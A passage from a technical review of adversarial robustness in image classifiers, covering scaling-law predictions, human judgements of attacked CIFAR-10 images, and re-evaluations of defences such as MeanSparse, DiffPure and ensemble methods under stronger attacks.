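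These results support the view that poor training choices limit robustness. A better balance between network size and data added 0.9 points with no extra computation, and researchers had missed it because they tended to enlarge networks without adding enough data. But the results also show diminishing returns. The WRN-94-16 took nearly seven times as much computation as the WRN-82-8 and scored 2.1 points higher. That is close to the 2.5 points the formula predicts for the same increase in computation with the best split between size and data.

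### The predicted plateau

The next table extends the formula to larger budgets, assuming the best split between network size and images.

| Training computation, FLOPs | Images from the best generator | Perfect images |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 10^23 | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| 10^25 | 80.2% | 85.7% |
| 10^30 | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| Unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

Each tenfold increase in computation closes about a quarter of the remaining distance to the plateau. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which was also about 90% in their small test with people, would take about 10^30 FLOPs. This is about 700 million times the computation used for the WRN-94-16, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. The best use of that computation would be to train a network with about 3 trillion weights on about 45 trillion perfect images.

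Scaling laws predict that robust accuracy will improve too slowly with more data and computation for scaling to be practical, and that it can never go far above 90%. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to be provably robust, still cites both predictions. The evidence for slow gains is much stronger because they are visible in training runs, while the plateau depends on E, which nobody can observe directly.

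The 90% figure also assumes perfect images. With images from the best generator in the study, the same formula gives a plateau of about 84%, so better generators could raise it by up to six points.

### How well the data determine the floor

The plateau is far outside the range of the data. For the runs with the best generator, the formula gives losses from about 0.94 with the smallest network and data set to 0.73 with the largest. The floor for perfect images is 0.48, so the gap between the best run and the floor (about 0.25) is larger than the spread across all those runs (about 0.21).

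Curves with quite different floors can fit almost equally well over so short a range. For example, a curve with an exponent β of 0.15 instead of 0.23 can match the original at 5 million and 100 million images if the other constants are adjusted. Between those points, the predicted losses differ by at most 0.003, or about 0.2 points of accuracy. Gowal and colleagues found a spread that large among runs that differed only by chance. Yet the curve with the smaller exponent has a floor 0.08 lower, which puts the accuracy plateau about six points higher. An exponent above 0.23 would lower the plateau instead.

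Runs at several network sizes constrain the constants more tightly than in this example. The fitted floor rose only from 0.48 to 0.49 when Bartoldson and colleagues added small networks trained on large data sets, which they had left out of the main fit. This check varied only the runs, so a different formula could still give a different floor.

They also fitted two other formulas. The envelope fit is a power law with no floor, fitted to the lowest loss at each level of computation. The bottleneck fit has a floor and an additional term that limits the benefit of adding poor-quality images. The next table compares the three fits. The middle columns are for images with an FID of 1.76, and the accuracies come from the same straight line as before.

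| Formula | Loss at 10^25 FLOPs | Robust accuracy at 10^25 FLOPs | Plateau with perfect images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope fit | 0.50 | 88.3% | None |
| Main fit | 0.61 | 80.0% | 89.8% |
| Bottleneck fit | 0.63 | 78.5% | 86.8% |

Bartoldson and colleagues regard the three fits as supporting similar conclusions. The fits do agree that, at budgets near those tested, the earlier record network was too large for its data, but they disagree about the limit. At 10^25 FLOPs, the envelope fit gives a loss of 0.50, which is below the floor of 0.55 or 0.56 that the other two assign to the same images. If the envelope fit is right, those floors are not real limits. The bottleneck fit is the most pessimistic, because its extra term leaves networks trained on the best available images at about 79%, however many images are used.

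Converting loss to accuracy adds more uncertainty. A straight line fits the data well (R² = 0.98), but the data only cover accuracies from about 56% to 71%. The line reaches 100% at a loss of 0.34 and would give 126% at a loss of zero, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. It is unknown whether the relationship is still linear at a loss of 0.48.

A floor in the loss does not by itself imply a floor in the error rate. The networks were trained with label smoothing, which teaches them to give the correct class a probability of only about 91%. A network that gave the correct class that probability for every image, attacked or not, would make no mistakes, but its loss would still be at least 0.09. The TRADES loss can therefore be above zero because of low confidence as well as wrong answers.

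An FID of 0 does not guarantee perfect data. A generator that returned copies of the 50,000 training photographs would score almost 0, but networks trained on its output would suffer from robust overfitting. StyleGAN2 also had a better FID than DDPM, but its images were no more useful for training. The last step from 1.65 to 0 therefore assumes that the generated images are as varied as real photographs.

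The number of images is an imperfect measure too. *Rethinking RobustBench* (2025) finds that training on the 1% of synthetic images most similar to the test images can give about the same robustness as training on all of them. This is not a fair training method, because it uses the test set to select images. But the result suggests that most of the images counted in D add little, and that a scaling law in D describes one way of sampling them.

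### A limit of the recipe or of the task

Even a precise value of E would not show that the task itself sets the limit. Every run used to estimate E had a WideResNet, SiLU activations, the TRADES loss with a weight of 5, and ten attack steps during training. The fit estimates what remains when N and D go to infinity and everything else stays the same. If TRADES pushed networks towards the wrong solution, or if WideResNets handled some shapes badly, E would include the resulting errors.

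The vision transformer of Wu and colleagues provides a partial test. It has 302 million weights and was trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats, but only 50 million of the synthetic images were distinct. Even if every image had been new, the formula for WideResNets would predict about 73% accuracy under PGD, or about 72% under AutoAttack. The transformer reached 74.97%, about three points above the AutoAttack prediction. The WRN-94-16 also beat its prediction, by one point. The real photographs mixed into both training sets may account for part of each difference.

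The constants therefore depend at least partly on the architecture. The result does not show that E depends on it, because 74.97% is well below the roughly 83% at which the formula levels off for that generator. The transformer could have the same E and approach it faster. Wu and colleagues found that, at 2,000 epochs, their smaller transformer was 0.6 points more robust than a WRN-70-16 and needed only 21.85 billion operations per forward pass, compared with 38.81 billion. Such efficiency gains could make 80% practical much sooner than the table suggests without changing the plateau.

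### Evidence from ImageNet

Researchers have scaled adversarial training further on ImageNet, where they can use real photographs from the web. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents the leading example, a training method called AdvXL. Its norm-bounded attacks use the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, so the accuracies are not directly comparable with those for CIFAR-10.

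AdvXL reduces computation by splitting adversarial training into two stages. The network first trains for a long time on shrunken images, usually against a one-step attack, and then briefly on full-size images against a three-step attack. On a small transformer, ViT-B/16, shrinking the images cut computation by 75% and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. The short second stage raised robust accuracy from 39.3% to 52.5%. When training images have captions instead of labels, the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption, using a fixed text encoder.

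The table shows robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack as the network, the data and the length of training grow.

| Network | Data added to ImageNet | Computation, 10^19 FLOPs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | None | 0.5 | 53.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | None | 1.7 | 55.0% |
| ViT-H/14 | None | 5.7 | 54.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet-21K, 13 million images | 1.7 | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16, longer training | ImageNet-21K | 3.4 | 58.3% |
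| ViT-H/14, longer training | ImageNet-21K | 6.3 | 60.5% |
| ViT-L/16, longer training | LAION, 400 million images | 8.8 | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14, longer training | DataComp, about 1 billion images | 26.6 | 68.2% |

With ImageNet alone, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H tripled the computation but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Wang, Li and colleagues also saw diminishing gains from longer training on that data. A scaling law fitted only to those runs might have put the irreducible error near 45%. But the same ViT-H design gained over 13 points when trained on more varied images, so the apparent floor was due to the training data. The floor predicted for CIFAR-10 could similarly depend on something that Bartoldson and colleagues held fixed, although they varied the data more widely.

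The largest AdvXL network, a transformer with a billion weights, reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, using about 16 times as much computation as the previous best, which reached 59.6%. Across the table, robust accuracy rose by almost nine points for each tenfold increase in computation, compared with about three points under the CIFAR-10 formula at present budgets. Some of the difference comes from ImageNet's lower starting point and from changes to the data and training method between runs. The authors saw no sign of saturation, but almost every large run used a different data set, so we can't tell from the table where accuracy would level off if the data set stayed the same.

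The next published gain was small. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) scaled both synthetic data and network size on ImageNet and reached 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. They also found that the training loss could oscillate and lead to overfitting, so large runs can fail for reasons that a smooth scaling law doesn't cover.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tests a different kind of robustness, so its apparent finding that data hardly matters does not predict accuracy against worst-case perturbations within 8/255. It compares 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks include colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the image, corruptions such as noise, and artistic renditions. None of them uses the network's gradients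 or limits the size of the change.

The comparison still shows why the effects of data and model size need to be separated. When data was considered alone, a tenfold increase was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attacks' success rate. But larger models also tended to have more training data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted data and model size together, the effect of data fell to 0.46 points, and the effect of model size was 12.5 points. AdvXL has the same problem, because its biggest networks were trained on its biggest data sets. Bartoldson and colleagues largely avoided it by training every network size on several amounts of data.

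### An experiment to separate the two limits

A direct test would repeat the CIFAR-10 grid with transformers and with a different training objective, using the same images for every recipe. Researchers would fit a separate floor for each recipe, preferably to the robust error to avoid converting from the loss. If the floors differed by more than the uncertainty in the fits, the higher ones would reflect limits of their recipes. If the floors agreed while the other constants differed, the common floor would come from something the recipes share, which could be the task, the generated images, or a weakness of all adversarial training.

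Researchers could rule out the images as a cause by treating a generator's output as the real data, as Gowal and colleagues did with BigGAN. Training and test images would both come from the generator, so the training data would match the test distribution exactly and never run out. Researchers could then fit the formula to small runs and check the floor it predicts against much larger runs, without extrapolating to an FID of 0.

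To isolate the effect of the task, they would also have to separate the attacked test images that people can still recognise from those that people cannot. If the task sets the limit, error on the recognisable images should keep falling towards zero as networks and data grow, while error on the others levels off. If both level off well above zero, the recipe sets the limit. People would have to judge the images again for each network, because an attack produces different images for each one.

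## Whether people can still recognise the images that fool networks

Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small version of this test on their WRN-94-16. They saved the attacked versions of the 2,629 test images that the network got wrong, and checked whether people could still recognise the objects. The network has made an avoidable mistake if an attacked image of a horse still looks like a horse. But if the image now looks like a dog, "dog" is a reasonable answer that the benchmark counts as an error.

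### The human study

Three members of the research team judged all the attacked images at their own pace over several days. For each one, they chose one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They also judged the 2,629 unaltered originals. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, served as a fourth judge of the attacked images.

On average, the three people gave the correct label for about 64% of the attacked images and about 89% of the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% of the attacked images correctly.

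Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked image invalid if it no longer recognisably shows the object its label names. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. A single correct answer with low confidence was not enough, because it could have been a lucky guess. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

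Some invalid images were ambiguous, with no clear object. Others were deceptive, meaning that the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The deceptive images seemed to have features of birds, deer or dogs that the originals lacked. In one, a horse appeared to have become a dog.

| Attacked images that the network got wrong | Number | Points of robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 1,902 | 19.0 |
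| Invalid, ambiguous | About 443 | 4.4 |
| Invalid, deceptive | About 284 | 2.8 |

Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273). Invalid images therefore account for about 7.3 of the 26.3 points the network loses, and errors on valid images account for the other 19.

The network also gets 632 test images wrong without any attack. Even if all of those are among the 1,902 valid images, attacks changed its answer on the other 1,270, which people could still recognise. By this count, such attacks account for at least 12.7 points of the shortfall.

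### How reliable the count is

Three people are too few to measure how often people would recognise an image, and these three were not independent of the research. They knew CIFAR-10 well, and the web page they used showed them their running scores, so they could learn what attacked images tend to look like. Both probably helped them, which would make the count of invalid images too low. Using GPT-4 instead of a fourth person had the opposite effect, because it was a weaker judge than the people and would less often supply the second correct answer that made an image valid.

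The rule can also err in both directions. Suppose an image looks equally like a horse and a dog, and each judge picks one of the two at random. At least two of the four will give the original label 69% of the time, so the rule would count most such images as valid. Other images may have been unrecognisable before the attack. The three people mislabelled about 11% of the originals, and the rule does not separate these failures from those the attack caused.

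A little evidence comes from people outside the team. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that was shown two images attacked within 8/255. Choosing from a short list of classes, the audience agreed with the network's wrong answers.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated people's accuracy on the whole attacked test set by adding the 1,675 images that the average person got right to the 7,371 that the network got right, which gives 90.46%. This assumes that people would make no mistakes on those 7,371 images, which they were not shown.

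People make mistakes on CIFAR-10 because its images are only 32 pixels wide. In *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018), 60 students classified the unaltered test images, with six students for each image. Their average accuracy was 93.91%. All six students were right on 7,929 images, and none was right on 29. The hardest images often showed animals that are easy to confuse, such as cats and dogs, rather than being blurred or noisy.

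The students' accuracy corresponds to 9,391 correct answers on the full test set. If about 2,330 of those were on the 2,629 images that fooled the network, as for the three researchers, then about 7,060 were on the other 7,371. Replacing 7,371 with 7,060 roughly corrects the estimate for attacked images, lowering it from 90.5% to about 87%. The true figure could be higher, because the students may have been less careful than the researchers. But the original estimate closely matches the 90% plateau predicted by the scaling law partly because it assumes perfect answers on those 7,371 images.

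### Small changes that alter what people see

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that whether small changes to an image can fool people depends on which network guides the attack. They perturbed photographs of 224 × 224 pixels using either an ordinary ResNet-50 or adversarially trained versions of it. Then 119 online participants saw the images for a fifth of a second each and chose among nine kinds of animal.

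Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. With perturbations from an adversarially trained network, at an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers differed from the original class. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Longer viewing times, up to 0.8 seconds, made little difference.

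A likely explanation is that a robust network ignores many of the faint patterns that fool an ordinary one. To change its answer, an attacker has to add something closer to the features that people use. As networks become more robust, the attacks that still succeed may therefore produce invalid images more often.

The budget in this experiment was larger than the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over the image, an ℓ2 change of 30 moves each colour value by about 20 of its 255 steps. A budget of 9, or about 6 steps per value, still had some effect, with 10% of people choosing the intended class. The comparison with 8/255 is loose, because an ℓ2 attack can concentrate its changes in the parts of an image that matter most. Gaziv and colleagues also found that images made using networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks, as the CIFAR-10 networks were, affected people much less than images made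 using networks trained against ℓ2 attacks.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes that alter an image's true label but leave a network's answer unchanged. They worked with MNIST digits, whose brightness values run from 0 to 1. An automated attack made each digit more like a similar digit from another class. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

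| ℓ∞ budget | Label changed, automated attack | Label changed, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network in the study had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. It gave the original label for 96% of the automatically generated examples at that budget, but agreed with people on only 63% of them and on only 12% of the examples edited by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original label even for images in which people no longer saw the original digit.

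The MNIST percentages do not carry over to CIFAR-10, because a budget of 0.4 is 102/255, far above the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The closest earlier evidence on CIFAR-10 comes from *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018). According to Tramèr and colleagues, the ℓ∞ perturbations in that paper reliably fooled people at 25/255, about three times the usual budget.

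The difference between 37% and 88% matters for CIFAR-10 because it shows that an automated attack can miss many changes that would alter what people see, even when it is designed to find them. AutoAttack does not search for such changes, so many more than 727 test images could have an unrecognisable version within 8/255, including some of the 7,371 that the network classified correctly.

The corrected score of 79.49% has the opposite problem, in that it may be too high. AutoAttack looks for any version of an image that fools the network, so an image in the invalid group may also have a recognisable version that fools it. Gaziv and colleagues found that a perturbation typically had to be about twice as strong to change people's answers as often as a robust network's. If the same is true on CIFAR-10, halving the perturbation that turned a horse into a dog might let people see the horse again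 but still fool the network. The network's failure on that image would then be genuine, and leaving the image out would inflate the score. Bartoldson and colleagues did not test the 727 images with weaker perturbations.

### Where robust networks and people disagree

Attacks on robust networks can fool people, but robust networks do not divide images into categories as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 images that two robust ImageNet networks labelled differently, each with high confidence. One label might be "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

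The four networks used to make the images matched people's choices 48.6–51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched them 85.0–86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, each network was right only about half the time.

The design leads to an average near 50% because the two networks always gave opposite answers, so a person who agreed with one had to disagree with the other. One network could still have matched people much better than the rest, but none did. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these networks agreed more with people.

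These disagreements are not failures of robustness as RobustBench measures it, because the generated images were not small perturbations of photographs. They do show that a network can be highly robust without sharing people's categories, so it is unsurprising that the WRN-94-16 failed on 1,902 attacked images that people could recognise.

Different robust networks also tend to fail on the same images. *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (2021) attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks separately. All 17 failed on 2,471 of the 10,000 test images, and none failed on 3,319. If each network had failed on a random half of the images, all 17 would have failed on fewer than one image in 100,000.

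Such a large overlap could mean that some images lie close to another class, or that networks trained in similar ways have similar weaknesses. Invalid images are unlikely to explain most of it, because the later study found only 727 of them, even though it used a more robust network whose attacks were probably more likely to fool people.

### Whether invalid images set a ceiling

A network is marked correct on an invalid image only if it gives the original label, even if a horse now looks like a dog. It could in principle do this for every test image if test images with different labels are as far apart as training images with different labels are. A classifier that stored the test images and their labels would then score 100%, even on invalid images.

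On new images, too, a learned rule can keep the original label after people have changed theirs, as the MNIST network with the proven guarantee did. Tramèr and colleagues explain this with an artificial problem in which one feature defines the true class and is either +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature is +1 or −1 and almost always matches the label in the collected data, although it has little to do with the class in general. An attacker with a budget of 0.99 can reverse the sign of the first feature but not the second. A classifier that uses only the second feature is therefore almost perfectly robust, but it is wrong whenever the attacker has changed the true class.

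In MNIST, the number of bright pixels seems to work like the second feature, because it helps to identify an 8 and survives large perturbations. CIFAR-10 could contain similar cues, such as water in the background, which might identify a ship even after an attack has disguised the ship. It is unknown whether such cues are reliable enough to let a network exceed the human limit.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained MNIST networks on digits that the attacker could shift and rotate slightly before perturbing them. This made high robustness at large budgets harder to achieve, and the networks agreed with people more often. This suggests that part of the earlier robustness came from cues that depended on the digits being neatly centred and aligned.

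Invalid images limit the score of a classifier that judges images as people do. It would get the deceptive images wrong, for example by answering "dog" where the benchmark requires "horse", and so lose about 2.8 points. It would have to guess on the ambiguous images. If the count of 727 invalid images is right, its score could be at most 97.2% with every ambiguous image guessed correctly, and at most 92.7% with every one guessed wrong. The limit would be lower if other test images also have deceptive versions that AutoAttack did not find.

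If the deceptive images also occurred as real photographs, the classes would overlap within the attack budget and no classifier could avoid errors. Asking people what they see cannot establish that such photographs occur, because an image may look like a dog and still contain traces of the attack that no real photograph would have.

Invalid images may affect training too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that, after the ten-step attack used in training, looked like something between a horse and a dog. Adversarial training would teach a network to call the altered image a horse. They suggest removing such images from the training data. Removing them might bring a network closer to human judgement, but it could also lower its benchmark score, because the benchmark counts the original label as correct even when the image is invalid.

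### A study that would settle the share

A larger study of the 2,629 images would be inexpensive. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) collected 511,400 judgments of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images from 2,571 people, about 51 for each image. Each participant judged 200 images for $1.50. Every 20 images, participants saw an obvious one as an attention check, and the researchers excluded those who scored below 75% on these checks.

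Collecting 50 judgments of each attacked image would take about 131,000 answers from roughly 660 people, who would be paid about $1,000 in total at the same rate. Peterson and colleagues already measured how well people recognise each original, so researchers could identify the images that became unrecognisable only after the attack. Fifty answers per image would also distinguish deceptive images, which a clear majority would assign to the same wrong class, from ambiguous ones, whose answers would be spread over several classes. Testing people on the attacked versions of the other 7,371 images would remove the need to assume that people make no mistakes on them, and would bring the total to about 500,000 answers.

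The study would also need attacks aimed at people. Sharif and colleagues used a suitable design, with 399 participants in three groups. One group saw unaltered images, another saw attacks meant only for networks, and the third saw attacks meant to mislead people as well, so no participant could recognise an attacked image from having seen its original. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, attacks meant to mislead people would give a better estimate of how many test images have an invalid version anywhere within the budget. Robust networks could guide these attacks, as they did for Gaziv and colleagues, and human editors could try to improve on them.

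To find out how many of a network's errors a classifier with human judgement could not avoid, researchers would have to search for other perturbations of each invalid image. They could weaken the original attack as far as possible while still fooling the network, then show people the result. If most of the 727 images became recognisable again, invalid images would explain much less than 7.3 points of the network's shortfall. Repeating the test on several networks would show whether invalid images explain a larger share of the shortfall as networks become more robust.

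## Whether measured robust accuracy can be trusted

The human study used the 2,629 images that the network misclassified, either without an attack or under AutoAttack. The network's score of 73.71% is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because AutoAttack may have missed successful perturbations of other images.

A change to a network can therefore raise its measured robust accuracy either by removing the perturbations that fool it or by making them harder to find. If much of the rise from 44% to 75% came from making them harder to find, better training has improved robustness less than it seems to have, and the remaining gap is larger than measured.

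### How a defence can hide its weaknesses

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. In gradient masking, a defence makes this gradient useless without removing the perturbations it would have led to. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists several ways this can happen. The gradient may be too small or too noisy, or it may point in the wrong direction. Developers can cause gradient masking without intending to.

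Extreme confidence is enough to make PGD fail. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 2 higher than each of the other nine scores, which gives that class a probability of 45%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 widens the lead to 200, so each wrong class has a probability of about 10^−87, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is then exactly zero and PGD cannot move from its starting point, even though the multiplication does not change the network's answer for any image.

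Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. An attack on its cross-entropy loss left 79.67% accuracy, while an attack with a different loss left 41.16%. They designed that second loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), to be unaffected by the scale of the scores. Its basic form is

DLR = −(z_y − highest score of any other class) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays the same. It is positive only if the network's answer is wrong.

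### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack counts an image as misclassified if any of its four attacks succeeds:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** is PGD with automatic step sizes. It starts with large steps, and when progress stalls it halves them and returns to the best point so far.
- **APGD with DLR** aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn, using a version of the DLR loss for a chosen class.
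- **FAB** searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer.
- **Square Attack** makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients do not affect it.

The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack. K-winners-take-all keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, and adversarial interpolation is a variant of adversarial training.

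| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| TRADES | 55.28% | 53.10% | 53.45% | 59.43% | 53.08% | 56.43% |
| K-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% | 68.7% |

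On the first two networks, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same robust accuracy and easily beat random search, as they should if the gradients are informative. On the k-winners-take-all network, random search beats all three, which is a strong sign of gradient masking. FAB leaves that network's accuracy at its clean value of 79.28%.

AutoAttack lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of 49 deterministic models by more than 10 points, and eight of those fell by more than 30. Adversarial interpolation, a form of adversarial training, lost 32 points, so adversarial training can still mask gradients.

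AutoAttack can also miss many of a model's failures. RobustBench lists k-winners-take-all at 7.40% robust accuracy because a longer random search found many more failures than AutoAttack did. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

### Scores that survive stronger attacks

For standard adversarial training, later attacks have found little that AutoAttack missed. RobustBench lists 11 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks that researchers also tested with MultiTargeted, the additional attack used by Gowal and colleagues. MultiTargeted lowered the networks' robust accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a newer attack called MALT reduced the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one test image.

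*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) tried a more thorough version of AutoAttack, with twice as many APGD steps and more random restarts, on several defences built around an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Accuracy fell only slightly for every defence except SODEF, which lost about nine points. The BETA attack of Robey and colleagues also gave nearly the same scores as AutoAttack.

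Most of these tests use gradients and could therefore miss the same perturbations. But after years of trying, researchers have not found an attack that greatly lowers these networks' scores, while the same effort has broken many other defences.

### MeanSparse and other additions to trained networks

MeanSparse raised the WRN-94-16's AutoAttack score to 75.28% by inserting a filter beside the network's activation functions after adversarial training. The filter replaces values close to a signal's average with that average and leaves other values unchanged. If the average is 2 and the threshold is 0.5, for example, 2.3 becomes 2 but 2.7 stays the same. The MeanSparse paper argues that small deviations matter little for clean accuracy but help an attacker.

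The filter also masks gradients. Its output is the same for every value between 1.5 and 2.5, so the gradient there is zero. The gradient therefore doesn't show an attacker that raising 2.3 to 2.6 would change the output.

An attacker can avoid this problem by using an approximate gradient for the filter. RobustBench reports results for APGD with this change. It also lists a similar case, SODEF, which adds a block meant to pull slightly different inputs towards the same stable internal state. The stronger test of SODEF included perturbations computed on the original network without the block.

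| Network and addition | Original network | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Peng and colleagues' network with MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WRN-70-16 with MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| WRN-70-16 with SODEF | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the apparent gain becomes a loss relative to the original network. The CIFAR-100 figures come from RobustBench's separate ranking for that dataset. On ImageNet, the MeanSparse paper reported a gain of only 0.08 points, from 59.56% to 59.64%. These results leave no good evidence that MeanSparse makes a network more robust.

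### Cleaning images with diffusion models

Diffusion purification tries to make an ordinary classifier robust by cleaning each image before classification. DiffPure, the best-known version, adds random noise to drown out the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. There must be enough noise to drown out the perturbation without erasing the object. *ADBM* (2024) found that adding more noise steadily raised DiffPure's robustness and lowered its clean accuracy.

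DiffPure's developers reported 70.64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that two features make such a system hard to test. The noise is different each time, so the gradient changes from one run to the next, and computing the gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. The original evaluation saved memory by using a numerical method that can give inaccurate gradients.

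*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) computed gradients through a shortened version of the denoising process and averaged them over many runs. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients through the full process. Both papers also tested GDMP, another diffusion purifier.

| Purifier | Developers' figure | Shortened process | Exact gradients |
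|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 70.64% | 46.84% | 55.96% |
| GDMP | 90.10% | 24.06% | 40.97% |

Exact gradients did not produce the lowest figures, so other details of the attacks must matter too. Every attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower figure is the better estimate if both studies tested the same configuration. Lee and Kim used 512 test images, which gives a standard error of about two points, small compared with these drops.

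AutoAttack was a poor choice for these defences. With gradients from the shortened process, it left DiffPure with 63.60% accuracy, while PGD left it with 46.84%. Attacks that crudely approximate the purifier's gradient were even weaker. One of them left DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, with 47.18% accuracy, but attacks with direct gradients reduced its accuracy to zero.

DiffPure may still give an ordinary classifier considerable protection, but its robust accuracy of 46.84% is only slightly above that of Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each image because they often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness.

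A diffusion model can also serve as the classifier. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) chooses the label that makes the image most probable under the model. Exact gradients for this method require second derivatives, so the paper's default attack used a simple approximation, although the researchers also tried exact gradients. In Lee and Kim's experiments, the same kind of approximation gave DiffPure a robust accuracy of 81.45%, which was 35 points too high. The diffusion classifier's evaluation also covered only 512 images. At a score near 75%, the standard error would be 1.9 points, so a lead of a point or two would not establish a record.

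### An ensemble of resolutions and layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and about 78% with a little added. The network receives noisy copies of each image at four resolutions. It makes a prediction from several of its layers, because an attack that changes the final layer's prediction from "dog" to "car" often leaves the prediction from earlier layers as "dog".

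A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then uses a middle-ranking score for each class, such as the third highest. An attacker must therefore fool several layers at once.

Attacks on this network also produced changes that people could interpret. For example, an image optimised so that the network would classify it as a cat had cat-like features. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that a network will be robust if attacks on it usually look meaningful to people.

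*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) tested this claim. They trained a network with the released code, and it reached 88.9% clean accuracy and 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. Their own attacks reduced accuracy to 10.9%. They used only 100 test images, but a drop of 51 points is far too large to be sampling error.

The random noise made the loss surface so jagged that gradient attacks got stuck, and CrossMax hid useful gradients. The largest drop in robust accuracy came from computing perturbations on a copy of the network that averages its layers' predictions and applying them to the original. If CrossMax had provided real robustness, most of those perturbations should have failed.

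They also tested the original attack code on a network modified to guarantee a successful perturbation near every test image. The code found one for only 60% of the images. This kind of test can expose a weak attack before anyone has built a stronger one.

Re-evaluations can contain errors too. Fort found a bug in the first version of this one that allowed perturbations up to ten times larger than the budget. The 10.9% figure comes from the corrected version. To guard against such bugs, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

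The re-evaluation does not cover the larger networks behind the 72% and 78% claims because they are not public. The 78% network may have real robustness from its adversarial training. But the robust accuracy of the version that others could test collapsed, which is a good reason not to count 78% as the record.

### A claim of 76.63% in 2026

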